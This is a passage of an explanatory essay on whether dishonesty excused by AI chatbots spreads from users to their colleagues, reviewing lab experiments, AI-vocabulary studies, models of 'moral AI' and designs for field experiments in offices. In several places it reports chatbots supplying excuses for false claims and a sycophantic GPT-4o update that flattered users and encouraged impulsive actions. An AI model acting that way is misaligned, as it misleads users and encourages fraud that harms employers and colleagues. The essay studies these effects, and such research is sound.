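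Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act before reaching their threshold or hold back after reaching it. With a little of this randomness, small gaps in the thresholds mattered much less. At one of their settings, a person with a threshold of 2 has a 45 percent chance of acting when only one other person has acted. So padding would probably have become widespread in the office in the first row even without the chatbot, and Ruth's claim would only have made it happen sooner.

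The experiments on lying give little reason to expect sudden cascades. In the online number game, people changed their claims by only about a tenth of the difference they saw, and in Rennes almost a third of participants never lied, even when they regularly received news about others. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, Gross and De Dreu (2020) measured how far people follow arbitrary rules that cost them money, then found that pairs and groups with at least one strong rule-follower cheated together less often, and that honesty spread more readily than cheating.

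*Why people follow rules* reports that 58 percent of an American sample and 55 percent of a Swedish one followed an arbitrary, costly rule. If the same share of an office followed the rules regardless of what their colleagues did, dishonesty would spread to less than half the office. But following a rule in an experiment doesn't show how someone would act after watching 40 colleagues break one.

### ChatGPT's words in human speech

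There are no population-wide data on how AI outputs affect honesty, but researchers have tracked another habit that people might pick up from AI models, their choice of words. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused certain words, such as "delve", so an increase in the use of those words after its release in November 2022 may reflect its influence. In writing, the increase is hard to interpret because people can paste in text that ChatGPT wrote. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), which examines news writing, cautions that detecting such words doesn't show whether human language itself is changing.

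Unscripted speech is more informative. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues extended the data in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) to April 2026 and now analyze 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. They compared each word that ChatGPT favored with a group of words it did not favor, weighted so that the group's combined use matched the word's use before ChatGPT's release.

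Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44 percent higher than expected from the comparison, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 percent. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found no such rise.

Use of "delve" then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15 percent below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Newer models also used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than before.

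An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that a chatbot's word choices can influence people's own. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

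Two other studies of speech partly agree. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found words typical of AI models becoming more common in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers may have used AI to prepare those talks. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, including clear falls in "crucial" and "realm". Anderson and colleagues found an overall increase in these 20 words but none in similar words not associated with AI. They leave open whether AI caused the increase.

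This research makes it plausible that one AI model can change a habit among many people within two years. It provides much less evidence about whether habits then spread from person to person. A podcast host who starts saying "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT or from a guest, and word counts can't show which. Yakura and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a single source in contact with many people influences even those who have no contact with it. But the simulation assumes that people copy one another, so it isn't evidence that they do.

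A word is also much easier to adopt than a lie. People can pick up a word without noticing, and using it breaks no rule and carries no risk. Someone who pads an expense claim usually knows it, and may feel guilty or fear getting caught. The decline in the use of "delve" suggests that people can also turn against something they associate with AI. They could likewise turn against excuses they came to recognize as typical of chatbots, although in the die-roll experiments, knowing that an AI had written the advice did not measurably weaken its effect.

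### A machine's strategy passed from person to person

One experiment has followed a strategy discovered by a machine through several generations of participants. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people collect points by moving between connected dots. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach much larger rewards, which people rarely think of trying. A machine learned it in about five minutes of training.

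The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Each player in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then recorded moves for the next generation to see.

In nine of the 15 groups that began with machines, people in every later generation learned the strategy, including the last generation, which had watched only other people. In the other six groups, the strategy reached the next generation but later died out. Of the 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered the strategy. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is strong evidence that behavior from a machine can spread among people who never observed the machine.

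Dishonesty, unlike this strategy, is easy to discover. Everybody can already think of inventing a taxi ride. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine can change a culture in this way only if its strategy is hard for people to discover, easy to learn and visibly better than what they already do. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, so the machines had little to add. An AI model could still make people feel that dishonesty is acceptable, but the experiment did not test whether that feeling spreads.

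How dishonesty spreads also depends on whether people can see who gains from it. About 87 percent of players chose to learn from the highest scorer they could see. An office has no list of who has gained most from padding claims, and people who pad successfully have good reason to keep quiet.

### Honesty in 23 countries

Comparisons between countries could indicate how much it might matter if AI outputs made rule-breaking seem more normal. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, ran a die-roll task with 2,568 students in 23 countries. They ranked the countries by an index of rule violations that combined corruption, the size of the untaxed shadow economy and weak political rights.

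The students rolled a die twice in private and had to report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money and a 6 earned nothing, so claims would average 2.5 if everyone were honest and 5 if everyone claimed the maximum. Students in countries with few violations claimed 3.17 on average, and those in countries with many claimed 3.53.

Dishonest AI advice raised the average report by 0.61 in a die-roll task with the same room for lying. If people received such advice before 10 percent of their decisions, the average would rise by about 0.06 without copying and 0.18 with a multiplier of 3, or between one-sixth and one-half of the 0.36 gap between the two groups of countries. That would be substantial, but the estimate depends on the same guess about exposure as before.

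Gächter and Schulz found that the estimated share of students who would always claim the maximum was unrelated to a country's level of rule violations, but the share who were completely honest was lower in countries with more violations. In the countries with many violations, the average claim was close to the 3.47 that would result if everybody reported the better of their two rolls. People who do this bend the rule but can still think of themselves as honest, because they did roll the number they report. If excuses from AI models worked the same way, they would mostly lead to more small lies like Ruth's, and few large ones.

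The study can't show that living among rule-breakers makes people dishonest, because something else about a country could affect both its rule violations and its students' honesty. For example, students in more individualist countries also claimed less. Nobody assigned students to countries at random, and 23 countries are too few to separate the effects of all their differences. The students are very unlikely to have caused the violations themselves, since Gächter and Schulz used the index from 2003, at least eight years before the experiments. Parents may also pass on attitudes to rules, so even a real effect could take a generation to appear.

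### Reasons to expect less, or the reverse

In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, AI and human advice changed readers' beliefs about what is common and appropriate by similar amounts, even when readers knew the source. This is some evidence that people don't treat an AI adviser as an outsider, like the actor in the rival university's T-shirt, whose conduct reveals nothing about their own group. There is more reason to think people would discount an AI's example, because an AI agent that cheats on a test is not a colleague, has no job to lose and doesn't keep the money. Nobody has tested whether people copy such an agent.

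AI models may also reduce dishonesty by replacing advisors who are more willing to excuse it. Honest advice had no visible effect in the die-roll experiments, which suggests that a chatbot's refusal to excuse a lie would do little by itself. But suppose 100 people are each considering a padded claim, and that friends would excuse 40 of them while a chatbot would excuse 10. If all 100 asked the chatbot instead of a friend, 30 fewer would hear an excuse. If each excuse raises the chance of lying by 14 percentage points, about four fewer people would lie. If the chatbot were more lenient than friends, more people would lie. Nobody has compared how often chatbots and friends excuse dishonest plans, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

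Other influences on honesty could also hide any effect of AI. Without AI, average claims in the 23 countries ranged from 2.96 to 3.96, a gap more than five times the larger of the two increases estimated above. A company that stops checking receipts might easily change its employees' honesty more than a chatbot does. A small effect on each person could still add up to a lot of money across a country, but it would be hard to detect among these larger differences.

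### Could well-behaved AI backfire?

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why AI systems that refuse to take part in wrongdoing don't necessarily help. The model is about cooperation, not lying, but the two raise a similar problem, since an agent that never misreports could put its user at a disadvantage against people whose agents do.

In the model, strangers meet in pairs and either cooperate or exploit each other through AI agents. In Ao and Wu's example, two cooperators earn 3 each, two exploiters earn 1 each, and a person who exploits a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Some people are selfish and always prefer to exploit. Others, called conditional cooperators, are happy to cooperate if they expect the other person to do so, but they can't tell which type of person they are facing. With these payoffs, if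 fewer than half of the population are conditional cooperators, everybody expects the other person to exploit them and does the same.

Now people can choose a "moral AI", an agent that cannot exploit, and the other side can see that choice. Suppose 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators. In the model, 70 percent of them adopt the moral AI. Other conditional cooperators cooperate with these adopters, but selfish people exploit them. On average, conditional cooperators now earn about 1.3 and selfish people about 2.1, while everybody would earn 1 without the moral AI.

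Everybody gains at first, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that types who earn more gradually become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40 percent toward one-sixth, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any longer. Everybody goes back to exploiting, and fewer people are left who would have liked to cooperate. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40 percent because both types would have earned the same.

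The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can turn a partner away, one possible outcome is that both types adopt the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. Both then earn 3, so conditional cooperators no longer do worse than selfish people. Other outcomes still favor selfish people, and the model doesn't determine which will occur.

Ao and Wu prove what follows from their assumptions but do not test those assumptions on real people. The most doubtful assumption is that preferences spread according to how much money they bring, since people also learn their values from parents, schools and friends. By contrast, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes several models in which a small share of artificial agents that always cooperate is enough to keep cooperation going in a whole population.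 The paper lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest as an open question.

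## How could the spread from AI to people be measured?

An experiment could track how dishonesty spreads from a chatbot's answer to the person who reads it, and then to that person's colleagues. It would have to differ from the way companies normally test their software.

When a company changes its chatbot, it often runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random sample of users and comparing them with the rest. Suppose the new version is less likely to excuse rule-breaking. Ruth gets the new version, which gives her no excuse, so she leaves the taxi ride off her claim. Daniel still has the old version, but he no longer has a false claim to copy, so he files an honest one too. The test shows no difference between them, although the new version changed what both of them did.

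A company testing a new version of its system usually needs to know how results would differ if everyone used the new version instead of the old one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that an A/B test gives a biased estimate of that difference when the two groups of users influence each other. In the recommendation systems the paper studies, they do so through data, because the old algorithm keeps learning from people who used the new one. The same could happen if a developer kept training an old chatbot on conversations with its replacement.

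An A/B test understates the full effect when people copy one another, but it can overstate the effect when they compete. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, give the example of job training that creates no new jobs. Trained people do better than untrained people only because they take jobs the others would have had, so training everyone would achieve nothing. Similarly, if Ruth and Daniel compete for a fixed bonus, her honesty might leave him more to gain by cheating.

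### Direct, spillover and total effects

A potential outcome is what a person would do under a particular assignment, whether or not that assignment happens. In an ordinary A/B test, each person has two, one for each version. If colleagues influence each other, Daniel's conduct also depends on which version each of them has, and an office of 20 people allows more than a million assignments, too many to estimate an outcome for each. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), by Athey and Imbens, describes the usual solution, which Hudgens and Halloran stressed in 2008. It assumes that only the share of colleagues with the new version matters, not which colleagues have it.

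Call the new version the strict assistant and the old one the ordinary assistant. Let Y(own, share) be the average die-roll report of people whose own assistant is strict (1) or ordinary (0), in offices where a given share of the staff has the strict one. For a share p, there are three effects:

- direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)
- spillover effect = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)
- total effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0)

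The total effect is the sum of the other two. Hudgens and Halloran call the spillover effect "indirect".

In an invented example, reports average 4.20 in offices where everyone has the ordinary assistant. In offices where half the staff has the strict one, its users average 3.88 and their colleagues average 4.08. The direct effect is −0.20, the spillover effect is −0.12, and the total effect is −0.32. An A/B test within the mixed offices would measure only the direct effect. If the spillover doubled when the whole office switched, a full switch would lower reports by 0.44, more than twice the effect measured in the test.

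The gap can be even wider. Baird and colleagues point out that people treated for intestinal worms soon catch them again if their neighbors still have them. Treated and untreated people in the same village may therefore end up about equally infected, even if treating everyone would work.

### A study in 600 offices

Suppose several employers with 600 offices of 20 people each already provide a chatbot for paperwork. Researchers create a strict version that differs only when someone is considering a false claim. It then declines to justify the claim and explains what the person can legitimately claim. The researchers keep both versions unchanged throughout the study.

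The researchers randomly choose 300 of the 600 offices to be mixed, and the other 300 keep the ordinary assistant. In each mixed office, they randomly choose ten of the 20 people to get the strict assistant. Baird and colleagues call this a randomized saturation design, where saturation is the share of a group that receives the treatment.

People work as usual for three months and file claims that some of their colleagues can see. A university then asks everyone to roll a die at home and pays them according to the number they report. Nobody can see a colleague's roll, so any spillover in these reports would have to come from what people learned at work about what is normal or safe. The researchers also measure a descriptive norm by asking a random subset of people how many of their colleagues they think would lie about the roll.

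| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Strict users and ordinary users in mixed offices | Direct effect |
| Ordinary users in mixed offices and everyone in all-ordinary offices | Spillover effect |
| Strict users in mixed offices and everyone in all-ordinary offices | Total effect |
| Everyone in mixed offices and everyone in all-ordinary offices | Average effect on an office that is half strict |

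Without the all-ordinary offices, researchers can make only the first comparison. The last comparison depends on the share of people they chose to treat because, as *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) notes, it averages the effects on treated and untreated people, weighted by the number in each group.

If people who never open the chatbot report differently in mixed offices than in all-ordinary ones, the influence must have come through other people, because these non-users haven't read its answers on their own screens. The researchers have to identify them before the study begins, because the strict assistant may annoy some users so much that they stop using it.

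A spillover would not necessarily be contagion. Daniel may see fewer false claims, but Ruth may also forward him the chatbot's answer, in which case he is getting advice rather than copying anyone. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, measured this kind of sharing among about 300 econometrics students in Chile. A random half received emails on how to study with an AI assistant, and 17 percent of the other half said they had received the guidance from classmates. In the office study, the researchers would have to ask people whether they had seen a colleague's chatbot answers.

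The design also assumes that influence stays within each office. If Daniel's closest friend works in another office, some of the effect will reach the comparison group and make the spillover look smaller than it is. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013), by Aronow and Samii, extends the method to influence that crosses group boundaries, but the researchers would then need to know who influences whom.

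Another problem is that if the strict assistant refuses to excuse the taxi ride, Ruth can ask another chatbot, which may excuse it. In Gallegos's study, 95 percent of the students who had not been sent the guidance used a general AI tool for studying. A study comparing assistants would still show what an employer gains by switching, but it would understate the effect of the excuses.

### How many people it takes

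The number of people needed in each arm, meaning each of the two sets of offices, starts from a standard formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

The quantities are:

- The effect is the smallest spillover the study should be able to detect, here 0.12 points, about a fifth of what dishonest AI advice did to its readers in the die-roll experiment.
- SD is the standard deviation of individual reports, here 1.5. Honest rolls have a standard deviation of 1.71, but lying pushes reports together at the top of the scale.
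- The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no effect.
- The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of exactly 0.12.
- The 2 is there because both arms' averages are uncertain.

This gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.0144, or 2,450 people per arm.

The study needs more people than that because reports from the same office aren't independent. Colleagues share a manager and habits, so each additional colleague provides less new information than a stranger would. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variation in reports that comes from differences between offices. If it is 0.05 and each office has 20 people, the sample must be 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, or about 4,800 people (240 offices) per arm.

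Even this is too few for the mixed offices, because only the ten people in each who have the ordinary assistant count toward the spillover estimate. The formula that Baird and colleagues derive for such designs gives about 5,950 people per arm, so the study needs some 600 offices and 12,000 people. A third set of offices, where everyone has the strict assistant, would show the effect of a full switch but require thousands more people.

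Having each person roll ten times would reduce the role of luck. If this lowered the standard deviation to 1, the basic formula would give only about 1,090 people per arm. But the differences between offices would remain and would make up 11 percent of the smaller total variation, so the 4,800 would fall only to about 3,400.

Whether 0.12 is a realistic target depends on how strongly colleagues copy one another (β). Suppose, very generously, that everyone would receive dishonest advice with the full 0.61-point effect if there were no strict assistant, and that the strict assistant prevents this for half of a mixed office. In the linear-in-means model, the other half's reports then fall by about β × 0.305 / (1 − β).

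| Value of β | Source of the value | Spillover | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Online number game | 0.03 | about 75,000 |
| 0.37 | Mergers of financial advisors' firms | 0.18 | about 2,650 |
| 0.61 | Military academies | 0.48 | about 380 |

If only one person in ten would have received such advice, each spillover would be a tenth as large, and each sample would need to be 100 times as large. Even with the influence estimated from the mergers, the study would need 265,000 people per arm. The study is therefore feasible only where most people consult the assistant at the moment they are tempted to cheat, for example because it is built into the expense form. A null result from ordinary office use would be only weak evidence against spillover.

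A laboratory experiment could follow one lie more directly. One person reads dishonest AI advice or no advice, then reports a die roll. A second person sees only that report, rolls a die and is paid separately, so the first person's lie gives the second an example but no financial reason to match it. If second players copy a tenth of the difference, as in the number game, their average report changes by 0.06 points, and the experiment needs about 9,500 of them per arm. That is a large sample, but an online experiment could recruit it without an employer's cooperation.

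### What field experiments have measured

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital experiment that comes close to this two-stage design, although it concerns medical care rather than honesty. At a public hospital in Sichuan, the researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 physicians, then offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked those physicians online. They did not offer it to patients of the other 62 physicians. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended diagnostic tests almost without reservation.

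The chatbot's advice affected consultations. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87 percent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23 percent. But the physicians did not treat their other patients differently. Patients without the chatbot had similar outcomes whether or not their physician also saw patients who had been offered it, and the differences between the two groups of physicians disappeared once the experiment ended.

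This shows that AI advice can influence a decision made by someone who never read it, since the physician writes the prescription. It is weaker evidence that the influence spreads no further, because the experiment lasted only a month and few patients used the chatbot. Only 17 percent of those offered it did, so it preceded about one in 12 of the selected physicians' online bookings. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to that level of exposure. Low use would weaken an office study in the same way. If half of the people with the strict assistant never opened it, the spillover would be roughly half as large, and the sample would have to be four times as big to detect it.

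Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos (2026) registered a study, *AI Adoption Spillovers*, of whether seeing classmates use AI makes students use it too. Students at four technical high schools in Mexico take tests on computers in randomly assigned seats, which determine how many classmates' screens they can see. The researchers record every screen. Two of the schools forbid AI during the tests. Using it there breaks a known rule for gain, so imitating a neighbor who uses it is contagion in the strict sense.

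The registry entry contains no results, and this part of the study may be too small to give a clear answer. With at most 220 observations, it could reliably detect only an increase of about 11.5 percentage points or more if 5 percent of students would use AI anyway. The planned analysis therefore treats the forbidden sessions as exploratory.

Workplace data on AI use are larger but harder to interpret. According to LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), Microsoft engineers had 216 percent higher odds of trying a new coding agent if more than a quarter of a particular group of their peers already used it. Those peers were not randomly assigned, so similar projects or a shared manager's enthusiasm could explain much of the difference.

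Researchers sometimes deal with spillovers by removing anyone connected to a treated person from the comparison group. This keeps spillovers from distorting the estimate of the direct effect, but it also discards the evidence on spread. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) removes scholars whose coauthors used AI to write. The estimated gains in productivity remain large, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't put a limit on how large the spillovers might be.

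No field experiment published so far appears to have measured whether AI use by some people changes the honesty of others.

### The weekend ChatGPT flattered everyone

Whenever a company changes its model, the change could also serve as a natural experiment, an event that alters people's exposure without a researcher arranging it. The best-known case is a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began introducing this version to ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the earlier version on April 28, which took about a day.

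The GPT-4o update looks like a promising test case. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, so few users could have planned around it. It also reached many people at once. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users. If approval from a chatbot makes people less honest, dishonesty should have increased that weekend.

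But the update reached everyone at nearly the same time, so researchers could only compare conduct before and after it, with no untreated group. Many employers' expense deadlines also fall at the end of the month, which could distort that comparison. Comparing heavy users of ChatGPT with people who rarely use it would help only if the deadlines affected both groups equally, and heavy users may well be more likely to have office jobs. People who read that the chatbot had become a flatterer may also have trusted it less, even after the rollback. OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including a new training signal based on users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, so a change in conduct would not show which of them was responsible.

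The update was also too brief to reveal much spread. It ran at full strength for about three days, mostly over a weekend, whereas Daniel padded his claim the month after he noticed Ruth's. Three days of altered advice would be hard to see in monthly expense records, even if it strongly affected its readers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on April 29 that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports. The two groups therefore had different versions for some hours, but people who pay for ChatGPT differ from those who don't, and a few hours are hardly enough to observe a change in honesty.

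OpenAI had a much better experiment before the launch, when it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Other users had the old version at the same time, so deadlines and news would have affected both groups alike. If the company had been able to observe users' conduct, it could have estimated the direct effect. Instead, it looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which seemed to favor the new version. Even with better measures, it could not have detected much spillover, because hardly any user in the test would have had a colleague who was also in it.

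### Outages and late arrivals

Researchers have studied stock trading during chatbot outages, when nobody can get the chatbot's advice. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading in the same stocks at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. In another study, described by Singapore Management University, trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level during outages. The researchers checked news sources to make sure no other service had failed at the same time.

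Chatbot outages are useful for studying trading because exchanges record every trade to the fraction of a second. They work less well for expense claims, because a user can wait until the chatbot returns or switch to another one. An outage also removes all of a chatbot's help, not just the excuses it supplies, so fewer false claims might only mean that people filled in fewer forms. Heavy demand can also cause outages, in which case the affected hours were already unusual. Public information about who lost access is often limited. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) records an outage on July 19, 2026 that affected users in Europe, the United States, India and Japan, but the evidence it mentions is just over 250 complaints.

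Researchers can measure changes over several weeks by comparing countries that had access to an AI tool with countries that did not. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares how petitions changed in each country. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in spring 2023 after a government ban, with developers in France or Portugal. This method assumes that the countries would have changed in parallel with equal access.

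Most people who influence one another live in the same country, so a comparison of countries would capture the direct effect and most of the spillover together, but couldn't separate them. It would also have very few groups, so an unrelated event in one country could distort the result. If Italy's tax agency had announced a crackdown during the ban, even data on a million Italians couldn't distinguish the crackdown's effect from the ban's, since all of them would have heard the same news.

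The longer the period a study covers, the more likely it is that something other than AI could explain a change in behavior. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) does not attribute changes in posting during 2024 and 2025 to ChatGPT, partly because search engines had begun summarizing answers and showing Reddit threads more prominently. A study of honesty over the same two years would face a similar problem if employers had changed their expense software during that time.

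### Who saw what, and when

When a developer changes a model that everyone uses, it creates common-source exposure. This is more like a shared shock, such as a rise in train fares, than a peer effect, because expense claims may rise in every office in the same week without anyone copying a colleague. The more people use the same model, the harder it is to find an office that an update did not reach.

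Records could separate the two, because people can be influenced by an excuse or an example only after they encounter it. The researcher would need to know when each person consulted the model, which version answered and whether it excused the plan. The researcher would also need the employer's records of who could view which claims, and when. If Daniel never used the chatbot and began padding his claims only after opening Ruth's approved claim, common-source exposure is an unlikely explanation.

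Withdrawing an update that led a chatbot to offer excuses for dishonesty provides another test, because people can keep copying each other after the excuses stop. If dishonesty kept rising among people who never asked the chatbot, mostly in offices where colleagues had, that would suggest contagion. People who had asked it might only have formed a habit, so a continued rise among them would be harder to interpret.

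Timing alone can't prove that a chatbot's answers spread cheating, because people who ask for excuses may work in offices where cheating was already increasing. Proof also requires random variation in the answers, which chatbots may already provide. They choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get an excuse one time and a refusal the next.

A developer could take the questions of people considering a false claim and submit each one 100 times to the same version of the chatbot to find out how often it gives an excuse. Suppose it gives one 40 times for Ruth's question. Among all users whose questions had that same 40 percent chance, only chance determined who got an excuse. Comparing the colleagues of users who got one with the colleagues of users who didn't would estimate the spillover without exposing anyone to anything new. The researchers would have to use only the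 chatbot's first reply to each user, because a person who badly wants an excuse can keep asking. They would also need to reproduce whatever the chatbot had stored about the user. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

### Measuring honesty at work

Die rolls are convenient, but they predict serious fraud poorly, so the study should also measure conduct that matters outside the laboratory, such as expense claims, timesheets and tax returns. Comparing total amounts would be misleading, because a good assistant also tells people about legitimate expenses they had forgotten. If Ruth learns that she may claim her train fare, her total rises without any dishonesty.

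Counting the false claims that an employer catches can also mislead, because a chatbot might help people write more plausible claims, so that detected fraud falls while actual fraud rises. The best remedy is to audit a random sample of claims equally thoroughly in all offices, checking each ride against the taxi company's records. The audits would probably make everyone more careful, which shrinks any effect but doesn't favor either arm. In schools, Balmori and colleagues avoid the problem of detection by recording the screens, which show the rule-breaking directly.

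### Access to the data

An AI developer can record what its chatbot told Ruth, and her employer has a record of what she claimed. Linking the two is technically possible. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, patients used a chatbot before 998 visits, and the researchers matched the conversations to medical records for 956 of those visits. They could do this because a hospital and a small AI company were both partners in the experiment.

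Without such partners, researchers know much less. Gallegos's assistant ran on ChatGPT and did not track individual use, so the study relied on what students remembered. Some evidently misremembered, since 18 percent of the students who should not have received the emails reported getting them directly. A developer's own records also have gaps. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a large workplace experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, notes that its usage data do not cover other AI tools.

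Researchers can depend less on developers by building an assistant on top of a commercial model and writing the strict and ordinary instructions themselves. That would be enough for the office study. But it wouldn't show what people ask their private chatbots at home, where they may be more open about a plan to cheat, because only the developers have records of those conversations.

A company that controls the data can also decide which results become public. *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026) describes a consulting firm that is running an AI experiment on its own staff and will share the data with academics at UCLA and Harvard Business School. Such arrangements allow research that outsiders could not do alone. Researchers studying whether a company's product encourages fraud should register their analysis in advance and obtain a contractual right to publish whatever they find.

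### Exposing people to dishonest advice

The die-roll experiments did little harm, because the money came from the researchers and nobody else lost anything when a participant lied. In a workplace, dishonest advice could lead someone to commit fraud and lose their job, and a debriefing afterwards would not undo that.

The office study avoids this by comparing the existing assistant with a stricter version, so nobody receives more encouragement to cheat than they would have anyway. However, if the existing assistant rarely excuses dishonesty, the two versions will hardly differ and the researchers will find little. The design also leaves people with the existing assistant exposed to excuses that the researchers suspect are harmful. That seems defensible while the effect is unknown, but the researchers should agree in advance on what result would lead them to end the study early and give everyone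 the strict version.

Consent is more difficult because a study of spillovers is about Daniel, who may never use the assistant that Ruth agrees to test. Telling everyone that the study is about cheating would probably change how they behave. A reasonable compromise is to tell all staff that researchers are comparing versions of the assistant and studying workplace decisions, let anyone withhold their data, and explain the full purpose at the end. An ethics board would have to decide whether that is enough for people who are included only because they sit near a user.

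Linked records also create a risk that the die-roll experiments did not. If Ruth asks an AI whether she can invent a taxi ride and then claims for it, the log and the claim together are evidence against her. An independent body should therefore match the records and remove names before any researcher sees them. The employer should never receive the conversations, and it should agree in writing not to discipline anyone on the basis of the study's data. It could continue its ordinary checks, because if Ruth's manager catches the false ride that way, the study has not made her any worse off.
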